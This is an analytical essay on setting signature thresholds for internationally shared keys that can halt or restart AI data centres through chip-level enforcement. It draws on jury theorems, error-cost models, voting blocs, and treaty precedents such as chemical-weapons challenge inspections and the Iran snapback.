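A restart order is only one way to bring a halted data centre back. States could also change the rules to exempt it, shut down the enforcement system, or transfer the keys to new holders who would sign a restart. If a restart takes eleven signatures and a rule change takes eight, a coalition of eight that wants the data centre running again will change the rules instead.

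All four routes must therefore satisfy the condition. If five keys can halt a data centre and the halt is meant to hold, at least eleven keys must be required for each of the other actions: restarting it, loosening a rule, shutting down the system and transferring the keys. The designers can set any of these thresholds higher, but setting one below eleven weakens the halt, so they cannot choose the thresholds entirely independently.

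A rule that lowers the largest legal training run to almost nothing has much the same effect on an AI developer as a halt order. The threshold for tightening a rule should therefore be closer to the one for halts, and the threshold for loosening it closer to the one for restarts. A chip can easily classify a change as tightening or loosening when the rule is a number, such as a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A new definition of a training run would be harder to classify, because it might restrict some projects and free others. The safest course is to apply the higher threshold to any change that the chip can't classify, though this would make many useful technical corrections hard to pass.

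A threshold of eleven for system shutdown lets any five states keep a hacked system running. Lowering the threshold would fix that but would also give a violator's allies a way out of a halt. The designers could instead make the whole system's authority expire, say after five years, unless eight states renewed it. Eight refusals would then end it, so five states could not keep an unwanted system running indefinitely. Expiry would not help with a hack in the second year, so there is still reason to keep some way of suspending orders while falling back on baseline permissions.

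### Halts that expire

An expiry date can make a halt easy to impose without making it permanent. Suppose five states can halt a data centre for thirty days. It then restarts automatically, with no signatures needed, unless eight states extend the halt for another ninety days. Any halt beyond that takes twelve states.

In the three-bloc example, the bloc of 5 could stop the bloc of 7's data centres for a month by itself, and for another three months with the bloc of 3, but it would need the bloc of 7's consent to make the halt permanent. A great power might accept this more readily than a five-key halt with no end date, though four months is a long time in AI development.

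The drawback is that a dangerous project also restarts if the states do nothing, or if they are still arguing about the evidence on day 30. An owner who expects fewer than eight states to support an extension can wait for the pause to end. The half-trained model stays in storage, and a month's delay may matter little to a project that takes a year.

Repeated halts can also defeat the time limit. The chip could prevent this by counting how each state uses its key and allowing it to sign only one emergency halt a year against the same data centre. With n keys, h signatures for each halt and a limit of T days, the longest total halt without an extension would be

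T × ⌊n/h⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For fifteen keys, five signatures and thirty days, this comes to ninety days. Blocs reduce the total, because some of their keys may be left over. The bloc of 7 could impose only one halt alone, with two keys unused, but it could impose two together with the bloc of 3.

Rationing signatures protects owners from harassment, but only by making every emergency halt use up a signature that the signing states may need later. A state that signed a halt in January because of a false alarm could not sign another in June when the danger was real. Another state might save its signature for a clearer case and wait too long.

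Expiry also depends on a clock that the owner can't change, since an owner could otherwise speed it up to end a thirty-day halt early or slow it down to extend a licence. Accurate timekeeping is one of Petrie and Aarne's design requirements. If chips took the time from signed messages instead, the signers could shorten or prolong a halt, so signing those messages would need its own threshold.

Frequent expiry gives states more occasions to bargain. If rules expire every month, a state whose signature the others need can ask for something in return twelve times a year. Longer lifetimes reduce this pressure but leave mistakes in place for longer. A short lifetime therefore seems better suited to a halt against one data centre than to the rules that govern every chip in the world.

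### Inspections that start unless somebody stops them

States have already agreed to treaties that give different actions different thresholds. For example, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any place under another member's control. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote, within twelve hours of receiving the request, to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

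It takes one request to start an inspection and 31 of the Council's 41 votes to stop it, so a government that is undecided, absent or afraid of the accused state helps the inspection go ahead. This rule is unusual for the Council. *Executive Council*, from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, explains that the Council normally needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance and in practice has generally worked by consensus.

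No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records none since the convention took effect in 1997. States have instead requested other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Syria makes it hard to believe that the rule has gone unused because it deters violations. In April 2018, the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) repeats a question from Paul Walker, an arms control specialist at Green Cross International: if the United States knew enough about the sites to bomb them, why didn't it ask for an inspection? The US government chose force even though it believed there had been a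 violation and had an easy legal way to investigate.

The text of the convention suggests some reasons for restraint. The accuser has to explain its suspicions and supply the information behind them, which may reveal intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council can examine whether the accuser abused its right and whether it should pay some of the costs. The accused state may also protect sensitive installations that have nothing to do with the treaty. A key-holding state that wanted to halt a rival's data centre could face similar problems, since it would have to convince four other states and might have to show them how it knew. Even if the threshold is low, these problems may deter governments from acting.

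An automatic right also depends on practical arrangements. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay a mission.

MIRI's draft borrows the name and mechanism of challenge inspections but reverses the voting rule. Its Executive Council must approve each inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. Under the chemical weapons rule, neither could vote on an inspection of its own sites.

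### Different votes at each stage of an inspection

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) makes it harder to start an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must vote in favour, so 22 can prevent an inspection by voting against or staying away. After that, the rules change with each decision, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organization.

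| Decision | Votes needed out of 51 | If too few members vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 | It doesn't start |
| Stop it after the first progress report | 26 | It continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 | The inspectors can't drill |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | 26 | It ends on time |
| Reject the inspectors' advice to finish early | 34 | It ends early |

An absence helps the accused state when members vote to start an inspection, allow drilling or grant more time, but it helps the inspectors when members vote on whether to continue. Opponents can prevent an inspection with 22 votes, but they need 26 to stop it after the first progress report. Drilling, which is more intrusive, needs fresh approval. Ending an inspection early is easy if the inspectors recommend it, because they presumably have the least reason to protect the accused.

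A shared key scheme could divide a halt into similar stages. Stopping new training runs might take fewer signatures than stopping work already under way, and a site could resume work once inspectors advised that it was safe, unless a large majority objected. The chip would then also need to recognize the inspectors' signature, which would make their office a valuable target for bribery or hacking.

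The test-ban treaty also separates technical changes from amendments. An amendment needs a majority of all members at a special conference and fails if any member votes against it. If the Council recommends a technical change to certain parts of the treaty's protocol, the change passes unless a member objects within 90 days. An objection sends the change to the members' conference for a decision. This looks like a good model for routine chip updates, where one suspicious government should be able to force a vote but perhaps not block every bug fix.

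No one has tested these thresholds in an inspection under the treaty, because it has never entered into force. All 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors must ratify it first, so any one of them can block the whole system, including the majorities the negotiators carefully chose for each stage of an inspection.

### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The World Trade Organization (WTO) takes the idea of an automatic decision further. Under the previous trade system, a ruling in a dispute needed consensus, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, members have adopted rulings automatically unless they all agree to reject them, a rule trade lawyers call reverse consensus. The winner would have to agree to reject its own victory, so in practice a ruling always passes once it reaches the members.

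In m-of-n terms, blocking a ruling takes n refusals out of n. No bloc, however large, can protect one of its members unless the winning party also agrees to block the ruling. An AI treaty could use the same rule for a finding that a state had broken a limit. The chips would apply a set penalty unless every key-holding state signed a cancellation.

But that moves the power to whoever makes the finding, and the members still have to choose who that is. At the WTO, members appoint appeal judges by ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked appointments, leaving the Appellate Body unable to hear cases. A government that can't block a decision will look for an earlier step it can block. For shared keys, that step might be appointing inspectors, replacing a lost key or paying for the signing offices, so each of these needs a threshold too.

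### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a much harder political test of the default outcome. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. Under the resolution's "snapback" procedure, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The earlier UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief.

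This reversed the effect of the veto. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block new sanctions, but here it could bring old sanctions back by vetoing the resolution needed to keep them lifted. Russia and China had agreed to a procedure in which they could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure in late August 2025. Amiri (2025), in *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, reported that South Korea, which held the UN Security Council's presidency, put forward a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

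A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to April 2026. Their draft also encouraged Iran to keep working with international inspectors, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). It failed by the same vote, four to nine with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the nine opponents as Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

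A resolution needs nine votes to pass. Neither draft came close, so the three Western vetoes made no difference. The sanctions returned only because the earlier resolution had reversed the default, so that they would return if the Council failed to act. The nine states that opposed the drafts had just enough votes to impose sanctions by an ordinary resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

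Russia and China refused to accept the result and treated the restored sanctions as invalid. Before the first vote, the Russian delegate told the Council that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for using the snapback. The Chinese delegate pointed to disagreement over whether the Europeans had properly invoked it, and blamed the crisis on America's 2018 withdrawal from the deal. The British delegate replied that the procedure required only that a participant give notice of a serious breach. In October 2025, after the sanctions returned, Russia and China joined Iran in a letter to the United Nations declaring that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule.

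That expiry date, 18 October, had also put pressure on the Europeans, because they would lose the snapback for good once it passed. They had offered to support an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but Iran did not meet these conditions. An emergency halting power with an end date could create the same pressure, because a state that is unsure about a rival's data centre may use the power while it still can.

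Snapback is also an example of a stop that is easy to trigger but hard to reverse. One participant could start the process, and one permanent member could complete it with a veto. Lifting the restored sanctions would take nine votes and no veto from any permanent member, including those that wanted the sanctions back. The American delegate said diplomacy could still lead to their removal, which is true only if the United States agrees.

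UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them, so Russia and China could reject the Council's decision and keep trading with Iran. Refusing would have been much harder if the decision had been an order to halt AI chips, and the chips checked only the order's signatures. The chips would have stopped even if Russia and China considered the order unlawful, and even if their objections were right.

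## Which error costs more, and what blocs do to the odds

A halt that no government can ignore does real damage if the evidence for it is wrong, and supporters of a great-power veto fear this error most. Supporters of a low threshold are more worried about a dangerous training run that nobody stops, because the damage may be permanent. Every threshold carries some risk of both errors, which a small model can estimate.

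Suppose fifteen states consider an order to halt a data centre. Each signs with probability 0.8 if the halt is warranted and 0.2 if it isn't. A missed halt occurs when fewer than m states sign a warranted order, and a wrongful halt occurs when m or more sign an unwarranted one.

If the states decide independently, the chance of a wrongful halt is the chance that at least m of them make the same mistake:

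Σ C(15, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to j = 15

Here C(15, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of fifteen. At m = 8 the sum is about 0.4%. A missed halt also takes eight mistakes at this threshold, so it has the same probability.

Now let the states form three blocs of five. Each bloc makes one judgement, as accurate as a single state's, and its members all sign or all refuse. At m = 8 an order needs two blocs, so the result is wrong whenever two or three blocs are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. The keys, the threshold and the accuracy of each state are unchanged, but each error is about 25 times as likely.

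The fifteen possible thresholds also collapse into three rules:

| Threshold m | Blocs needed | Missed halts | Wrongful halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | One | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 6–10 | Two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 11–15 | Three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

When one bloc is enough to order a halt, a needed halt is missed only if all three blocs overlook the danger (0.2³ = 0.8%), but harmless hardware keeps running only if all three correctly refuse (0.8³ = 51.2%). When all three blocs must agree, a needed halt goes through 51.2% of the time, and harmless hardware is halted 0.8% of the time.

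The percentages apply to each vote. If the states reviewed ten harmless data centres, with fresh evidence each time, the two-bloc rule would have a 67% chance of wrongly halting at least one. The three-bloc rule would have an 8% chance, and the one-bloc rule would almost certainly do so.

### Fifteen votes, three opinions

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains why the independent states do so well. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

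In the example, one state is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three independent states 10.4%, and a majority of fifteen independent states 0.4%. If the fifteen states vote in three solid blocs, their error rate is 10.4%, the same as for three independent states. The other twelve keys may make theft harder, but they don't make the decision more accurate. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* states the condition for independence in its abstract, which requires each person to vote on their own best judgement "rather than in alliance with a block or faction".

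Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities can still become almost infallible when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is small enough. Adding more states to three solid blocs doesn't reduce the average correlation. With fifteen states in three equal blocs, 30 of the 105 pairs always vote alike, or 29%. With 150 states, the figure is 33%.

Correlation can make a group's decisions less accurate as well as waste votes. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) treats perfectly correlated jurors as equivalent to one juror. It also describes earlier work in which every pair of jurors has the same positive correlation. In that model, if the jurors are barely competent and strongly correlated, the jury can do worse than any one of them, and adding jurors can make it less accurate.

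Real blocs will seldom be perfectly solid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which voters copy an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose each bloc has one leading state, and each of the other four copies it half the time and otherwise judges for itself. At m = 8, each error then has a probability of 5.1%, which is twelve times the probability with independent states and roughly halfway between that and the probability with solid blocs.

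States can also err together without belonging to a bloc, because they may rely on the same satellite images or the same inspectors' report. Secret voting doesn't prevent this. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, and each state has only a 20% chance of being right in those cases but does slightly better in ordinary ones, so that it is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of fifteen states will be wrong about 10% of the time, almost as often as with three solid blocs. Separate sources of evidence might fix this, but breaking up alliances would not.

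### The ratio that decides the threshold

Choosing among the three rules requires weighing the errors by both their cost and how often they can arise. Let

R = (chance that a proposed halt is warranted × cost of missing it) ÷ (chance that it is unwarranted × cost of imposing it)

If one proposed halt in five is warranted and missing a warranted halt does eight times as much harm as a wrongful halt, R is (0.2 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.

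The expected costs, in units of the bottom half of that fraction, are:

- one bloc needed: 0.008R + 0.488
- two blocs needed: 0.104R + 0.104
- three blocs needed: 0.488R + 0.008

The one-bloc rule has a lower expected loss than the two-bloc rule when 0.096R is more than 0.384, which means R is above 4. The three-bloc rule has the lowest expected loss when R is below 1/4. When R is between 1/4 and 4, requiring two of the three blocs is best.

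The number 4 comes from the accuracy of the blocs. A bloc is four times as likely to sign when the danger is real as when it isn't, and four times as likely to refuse when it isn't. One signature and two refusals therefore multiply the odds of danger by 4 × 1/4 × 1/4, which is 1/4. A halt is worth imposing on such weak evidence only if R is above 4. More accurate blocs would widen the range of R in which the two-bloc rule is best. If blocs were right 90% of the time, the range would run from 1/9 to 9. At 60%, it would run only from 2/3 to 1.5, and the best threshold would depend almost entirely on which error is worse.

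If R is above 64, even three refusals are not reassuring enough to keep the hardware running, so it should stop without anyone's signature, which amounts to a ban. If R is below 1/64, the hardware should keep running even if there are three signatures to stop it.

This is a small case of a general result. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derived the best special majority from the size of the group, the ability of its members and the initial bias towards the status quo. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, generalized such results, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a version of the formula and a proof. For n independent states that are each right with probability p, whether or not the halt is warranted, it reduces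 to

m = ½ × [n − ln R ÷ ln(p/(1 − p))], rounded up

With fifteen independent states and p = 0.8, m = 8 is best for R between 1/4 and 4, and each further sixteenfold rise in R lowers the best m by one. A threshold of five, the 30% off-switch, becomes best only when R exceeds 1,024. With three solid blocs, it is among the best once R exceeds 4. Blocs therefore strengthen the argument for an extreme threshold, whichever error is worse, because fewer independent opinions provide less evidence to outweigh the difference in harm between the two errors. They also make the extreme threshold perform much worse, since m = 5 produces wrongful halts 16% of the time with independent states and 49% of the time with three blocs.

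When three blocs hold 7, 5 and 3 keys, a threshold of five lets either of the larger two order a halt alone. The chance of a missed halt is 4% and of a wrongful one 36%. This rule costs the same as the one-bloc and two-bloc rules when R is exactly 4, and more than the better of the two at any other value. The same comparison holds for every threshold from 4 to 7, and thresholds from 9 to 12 produce a similar tie at R = 1/4. If the three blocs are equally accurate, their opinions should carry equal weight, regardless of how many keys each holds.

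In Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's formula, the best rule gives more weight to states that are right more often, regardless of their population or computing power. Suppose one bloc is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%, with R = 1. The first bloc's opinion shifts the odds by a factor of 19, and the other two together by 16, so the best rule is to follow the first bloc and ignore the others. A treaty is unlikely to include that rule, partly because every bloc would claim to be the accurate one.

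### Where the costs may reverse

The same calculation applies to system shutdown, where the two errors are leaving a hacked system on and switching off a sound one. Suppose one shutdown request in ten is warranted, and a wrongful shutdown does twice as much harm as a missed one. R is then (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 2), or about 1/18, so all three blocs should have to sign. That rule leaves a hacked system on in almost half the cases where it should be shut down, and in every case if the bloc that captured the system refuses to sign.

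The answer could change if the chips fell back on a permanent baseline of small clusters and approved models, because a wrongful shutdown would then do much less harm. If it did only a fifth as much harm as a missed one, R would rise to about 0.56, and two blocs should be enough. Negotiators therefore need to know what the chips will do after a shutdown before they set the threshold for it.

If the states' beliefs have not changed since they chose the rule for halts, they need no separate calculation for restarting a halted data centre, because a wrongful restart is the same mistake as a missed halt. If R is above 4 for halts, it is below 1/4 for restarts, so one bloc should be able to halt the hardware and all three should have to agree to restart it. This also satisfies the earlier condition that prevents two separate groups from giving opposite orders.

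### The price of agreement

The model treats signatures as effortless and immediate, but governments have to bargain for them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock included the time and effort of bargaining in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), their study of how a rational person would choose a voting rule. Econlib reprints the chapter that sets out their theory under the title *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*.

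The chapter divides the cost of a rule into two parts. External costs are the harm a person expects from other people's decisions, and they fall as more people have to agree. Decision-making costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, plus the value of bargains that fail. These rise slowly at low thresholds, where a member who asks too much can be replaced, and steeply near unanimity, where nearly every signature is needed and members can gain by holding out. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

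When states share the keys that can halt a data centre, its owner bears an external cost if the others halt it. Slow bargaining over a dangerous run has the same effect as a missed halt until the bargaining ends. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Rule of Unanimity* (Econlib) that they would choose unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort. But unanimity protects a state only from collective decisions, not from a neighbour's laboratory, which can do its damage while the states fail to decide.

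Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take their property, but to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services and for general laws, which treat everyone alike. A state with large data centres will probably regard a halt as confiscation, while a state without any may regard it as a public service like fire safety.

Their analysis gives no reason to favour a bare majority. The political economist Dennis Mueller argued that thresholds of half or less have another disadvantage, because opposite decisions can both pass. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) respond with the example of the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine justices can agree to hear a case and the other five can't undo it. A low threshold for halts can work the same way if restarts have a higher one.

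Dougherty and colleagues also tested the two costs with a hundred simulated voters in groups of 35, 30 and 35. The average loss from decisions that went against a voter stayed nearly flat for thresholds below 45, fell sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above that. So even without solid blocs, many thresholds had practically the same effect. In another simulation, a high threshold blocked proposals that would have benefited everyone, because one group misjudged its own interests.

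The best rule can also lie at an extreme, or there can be more than one, as *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out in a reply to Buchanan and Tullock. In the three-bloc model, a standing ban is best when R is above 64, and the thresholds from 6 to 10 all tie for best when R is 1.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged the limitation of their theory that matters most for shared keys. The theory assumes that people don't know whether they will usually be on the winning or the losing side, so each has reason to choose a rule that is good for everybody. They wrote that it has little relevance where a sharp division makes permanent coalitions predictable and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. The United States and China can already guess whose data centres other states will want to halt, so they are likely to argue for thresholds that suit their own position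 and to present them as the result of cost estimates.

### When states vote their interests

A state whose own data centre faces a halt will probably refuse to sign, whatever the evidence. A rival may sign for equally bad reasons. The next table gives the chances of a missed halt and a wrongful halt, in that order, for three blocs of five.

| Blocs needed | All three judge honestly | The target always refuses | The target always refuses and a rival always signs |
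|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% / 48.8% | 4% / 36% | 0% / 100% |
| Two | 10.4% / 10.4% | 36% / 4% | 20% / 20% |
| Three | 48.8% / 0.8% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

If only the target votes in its own interest, the one-bloc rule is best whenever R is above 1, rather than only when R is above 4. If a rival also signs automatically, it can halt the target whenever it likes under the one-bloc rule. The two-bloc rule then leaves the decision to the third bloc, the only one still looking at the evidence. That bloc is right 80% of the time, which is no better than a single state but much better than a rule that always gives the same answer. This advantage disappears if the third bloc depends on either of the others.

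Self-interested votes can serve the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which each voter tries to judge only what is best for itself, and the majority still tends to find the option best for most of them. But a majority vote counts how many states gain, not how much they gain. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* notes that protecting minorities efficiently requires a threshold adjusted to how strongly people feel. Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority is best when the situation is symmetric, but a halt in which one state loses its AI industry and most others lose nothing is far from symmetric.

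*On the Optimal Majority Rule* derives a more specific threshold for a body that considers random proposals until one passes. Too low a threshold lets poor proposals through, and unanimity causes excessive delay. In the model, the best threshold, as a share of members, equals the chance that a given member does better than the group's average under a proposal. Suppose a typical rule change gives twelve states a benefit of 1 each and the three with the largest data centres a loss of 10 each. The average is a loss of 1.2, so twelve of the fifteen do better than average, and the best threshold is twelve signatures. Those twelve states could still pass the harmful change, so the threshold is a weak safeguard if they form a bloc.

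### Signing against one's own judgement

Even states that all want the correct decision may not sign honestly. Suppose all three blocs have to sign and R is 1. A bloc that sees no danger knows that its refusal matters only if the other two have signed. In that case two blocs have seen danger and one hasn't, so the halt is four times as likely to be worthwhile as not. The third bloc should therefore sign even though its own evidence shows no danger.

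If one bloc always signs for this reason, missed halts fall from 48.8% to 36% and wrongful halts rise from 0.8% to 4%, which is an improvement when R is 1. If all three blocs reason this way, every order passes. But when one bloc can pass an order alone, a bloc that sees danger has a reason not to sign, because it knows its signature will matter only if the others saw none.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that when a rule counts all votes equally, honest voting is rational for everyone only if the threshold is the best one available. In this example, changing the rule to two blocs out of three would remove the incentive to misreport. A threshold chosen for the wrong value of R can therefore produce error rates very different from those in the first table.

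A common reply is that few voters reason like this, because they may be unable to, may talk beforehand, or may want to vote sincerely. Voting sincerely is easy in a large electorate, where a single vote hardly ever matters. Among fifteen independent states with m = 8, one state decides the result about 0.9% of the time. With three equal blocs, each decides it 32% of the time. Blocs therefore have much more reason to vote strategically, and more still if they can see who has signed before they commit.

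### Three governments, one catastrophe

Governments will also disagree about R, even if they agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose three of them accept that a missed halt does a thousand times as much harm as a wrongful one. The first thinks one halt request in a hundred would be warranted, which makes R about 10, so it wants any one bloc to be able to halt the hardware. The second thinks one in a thousand would be, which makes R about 1, so it wants to require two blocs. The third thinks one in ten thousand would be and wants to require all three. They disagree about how often halt requests will be unwarranted, so more evidence about the damage from a catastrophe would not settle their argument.

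They don't need to agree on an exact figure, since any R between 1/4 and 4 leads to the same rule. But R can also change with the threshold. Suppose one request in five is warranted and a missed halt is twenty times as bad as a wrongful one, so that R is 5 and one bloc should be enough. Once halts are this easy to obtain, states may request them on weaker evidence. If the number of requests doubles and all the new ones are unwarranted, only one in ten is warranted, and R falls to about 2.2. Two blocs should then have to sign. A low threshold would remain the best choice only with some penalty for careless requests, and that penalty would also discourage a state that was unsure but right.

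## How independently states decide

Whatever the two errors cost, the best threshold also depends on how many separate judgements the keys represent. In the model of halt orders, tying fifteen independent states into three solid blocs made each error about 25 times as likely. Real governments fall somewhere between those extremes. Survey statistics offers a way to put a number on it, the effective number of voters:

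n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two states' votes. The correlation is 1 for two states that always vote alike, 0 for two whose votes are unrelated, and −1 for two that always vote against each other. With 15 keys and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 15 / 5.2, or about 2.9.

The formula comes from how much the share of states that sign varies from one decision to the next. If a signature counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and each state's vote has variance v, the share has variance v/n when the states vote independently and v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n when the average correlation between their votes is ρ. The effective number is the number of independent states that would produce the same variance. Pollsters make this correction when they interview several people from one household, whose answers give less information than those of the same number of strangers.

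| Average correlation ρ | Effective voters, 15 keys | Effective voters, 150 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If ρ stays the same as states join, the effective number of voters cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, giving keys to another 135 states adds less than half an effective voter. Lowering ρ to 0.1 without adding any states more than doubles the effective number.

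When the members of each bloc always vote together and the blocs decide independently, the number of effective voters is simply 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the blocs' shares of the keys. Three blocs of five keys give 3 effective voters, and blocs of 7, 5 and 3 keys give about 2.7.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include the threshold m, so the size of the largest bloc has to be checked separately. Suppose eight states form a solid bloc and the other seven decide independently. The effective number is 3.2, slightly higher than for three blocs of five. But at m = 8 the bloc of eight decides everything by itself, which no bloc of five can do.

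The formula can give absurd results when blocs are rivals. If two blocs of seven always vote against each other and the fifteenth state votes independently, the tally only varies between 7 and 8. The formula then gives 225 effective voters, even though at m = 8 the fifteenth state alone decides every vote.

A subtler difficulty is that competent states will often agree because they are right. In the model of halt orders, independent states are each right 80% of the time. If half of the requests are warranted, the votes of any two states have a correlation of 0.36 because both are responding to the same facts. With that correlation, the formula gives 2.5 effective voters for fifteen states, even though they never consult each other.

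The relevant ρ is therefore the correlation between the states' errors, after controlling for the merits of each case. In a dispute over a halt order, governments disagree about those merits. A voting record alone can't distinguish a bloc from states that all read the evidence correctly, so the value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

### Positions in the General Assembly

The largest record of how states vote comes from the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Researchers long measured alignment by counting how often two states voted the same way. But that measure also depends on the agenda. If the Assembly votes more often on an issue that divides two countries, they seem to drift apart even if neither has changed its policy.

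*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) places each state on a single line for every year from 1946 to 2012. A state's position, called its ideal point, reflects its attitude towards the US-led liberal order. The model treats yes, abstain and no as ordered steps, and uses the content of resolutions to keep the scale comparable from year to year.

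*Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025), which compares distances between ideal points with another index of alignment, reports that these distances now range from 0 to about 5.4. It cautions that they describe relative positions, not the intensity of the relationship between two countries. This matters for shared keys because two governments can have similar ideal points without ever coordinating, while a client state that usually votes independently might still sign when its patron insists.

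In *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, Gallop and Minhas object that ideal points miss the wider pattern of relationships among states. For example, two small states that have few dealings with each other might vote alike because both depend on the same larger one. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) asked whether one dimension was enough to describe states' voting positions.

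*Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) uses countries' votes and GDP per capita to sort them into groups instead of placing them on a line. Groups are closer to what a treaty negotiator needs, but two countries could share one of these groups partly because their incomes are similar, which is not evidence that they would refuse a halt order together.

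### Votes on AI and autonomous weapons

Some states break with their usual blocs when voting on AI. The table lists four votes from 1 December 2025, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and a committee vote from November 2026.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States and Russia against, China abstaining |
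| AI in the military | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States and Russia against |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain and France against |
| Steps towards a world without nuclear weapons | 147 | 5 | 26 | Russia and China against |
| Russian draft on AI governance (2026) | 79 | 57 | 47 | Russia proposed it, the United States and European Union objected |

The United States and Russia both voted against all three texts on AI and autonomous weapons. The press release also names every opponent in six other disarmament votes that day, and exactly one of the two countries voted no in each. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, noted that both countries had also opposed two of the AI texts when the Assembly's disarmament committee approved them in November.

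Shared interests explain this better than alliance does, since both countries have large armed forces that want to use AI. Most treaties would put them in opposite blocs, yet both could refuse the same restriction on military data centres. Using a single ρ for all actions would hide this.

Positions can also change quickly. In 2024 the United States voted for the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. A year later it voted with those three, along with Burundi and Israel.

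Several smaller states voted with different groups on different texts. Argentina joined the United States in opposing the text on nuclear command but abstained on the other two. Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons, and the United States was the only one of their NATO allies to vote against that text. Saudi Arabia abstained on autonomous weapons and military AI.

The vote on the Russian draft, which would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, looked more like a contest between the West and its critics. Ireland spoke against it for the European Union, and Canada did so for itself, Australia and New Zealand, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted no. But Paraguay also voted no, Mexico voted yes, and Zambia abstained because no funding had been secured for poorer countries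 to take part in the next round of talks. Zambia's reason had little to do with either camp, and funding could presumably change its vote.

These tallies don't translate directly to keys, because a chip counts only signatures. The Russian draft passed with 79 votes because the committee ignores abstentions, but 79 signatures out of 193 would be 41%, well short of a majority. Absences also lower the count. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) gives the committee vote as 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. When the text went to the full Assembly, eight more states took part and the yes votes rose by eight. Studies of alignment often drop absent states from the data, but under an m-of-n threshold, absence has the same effect as refusal.

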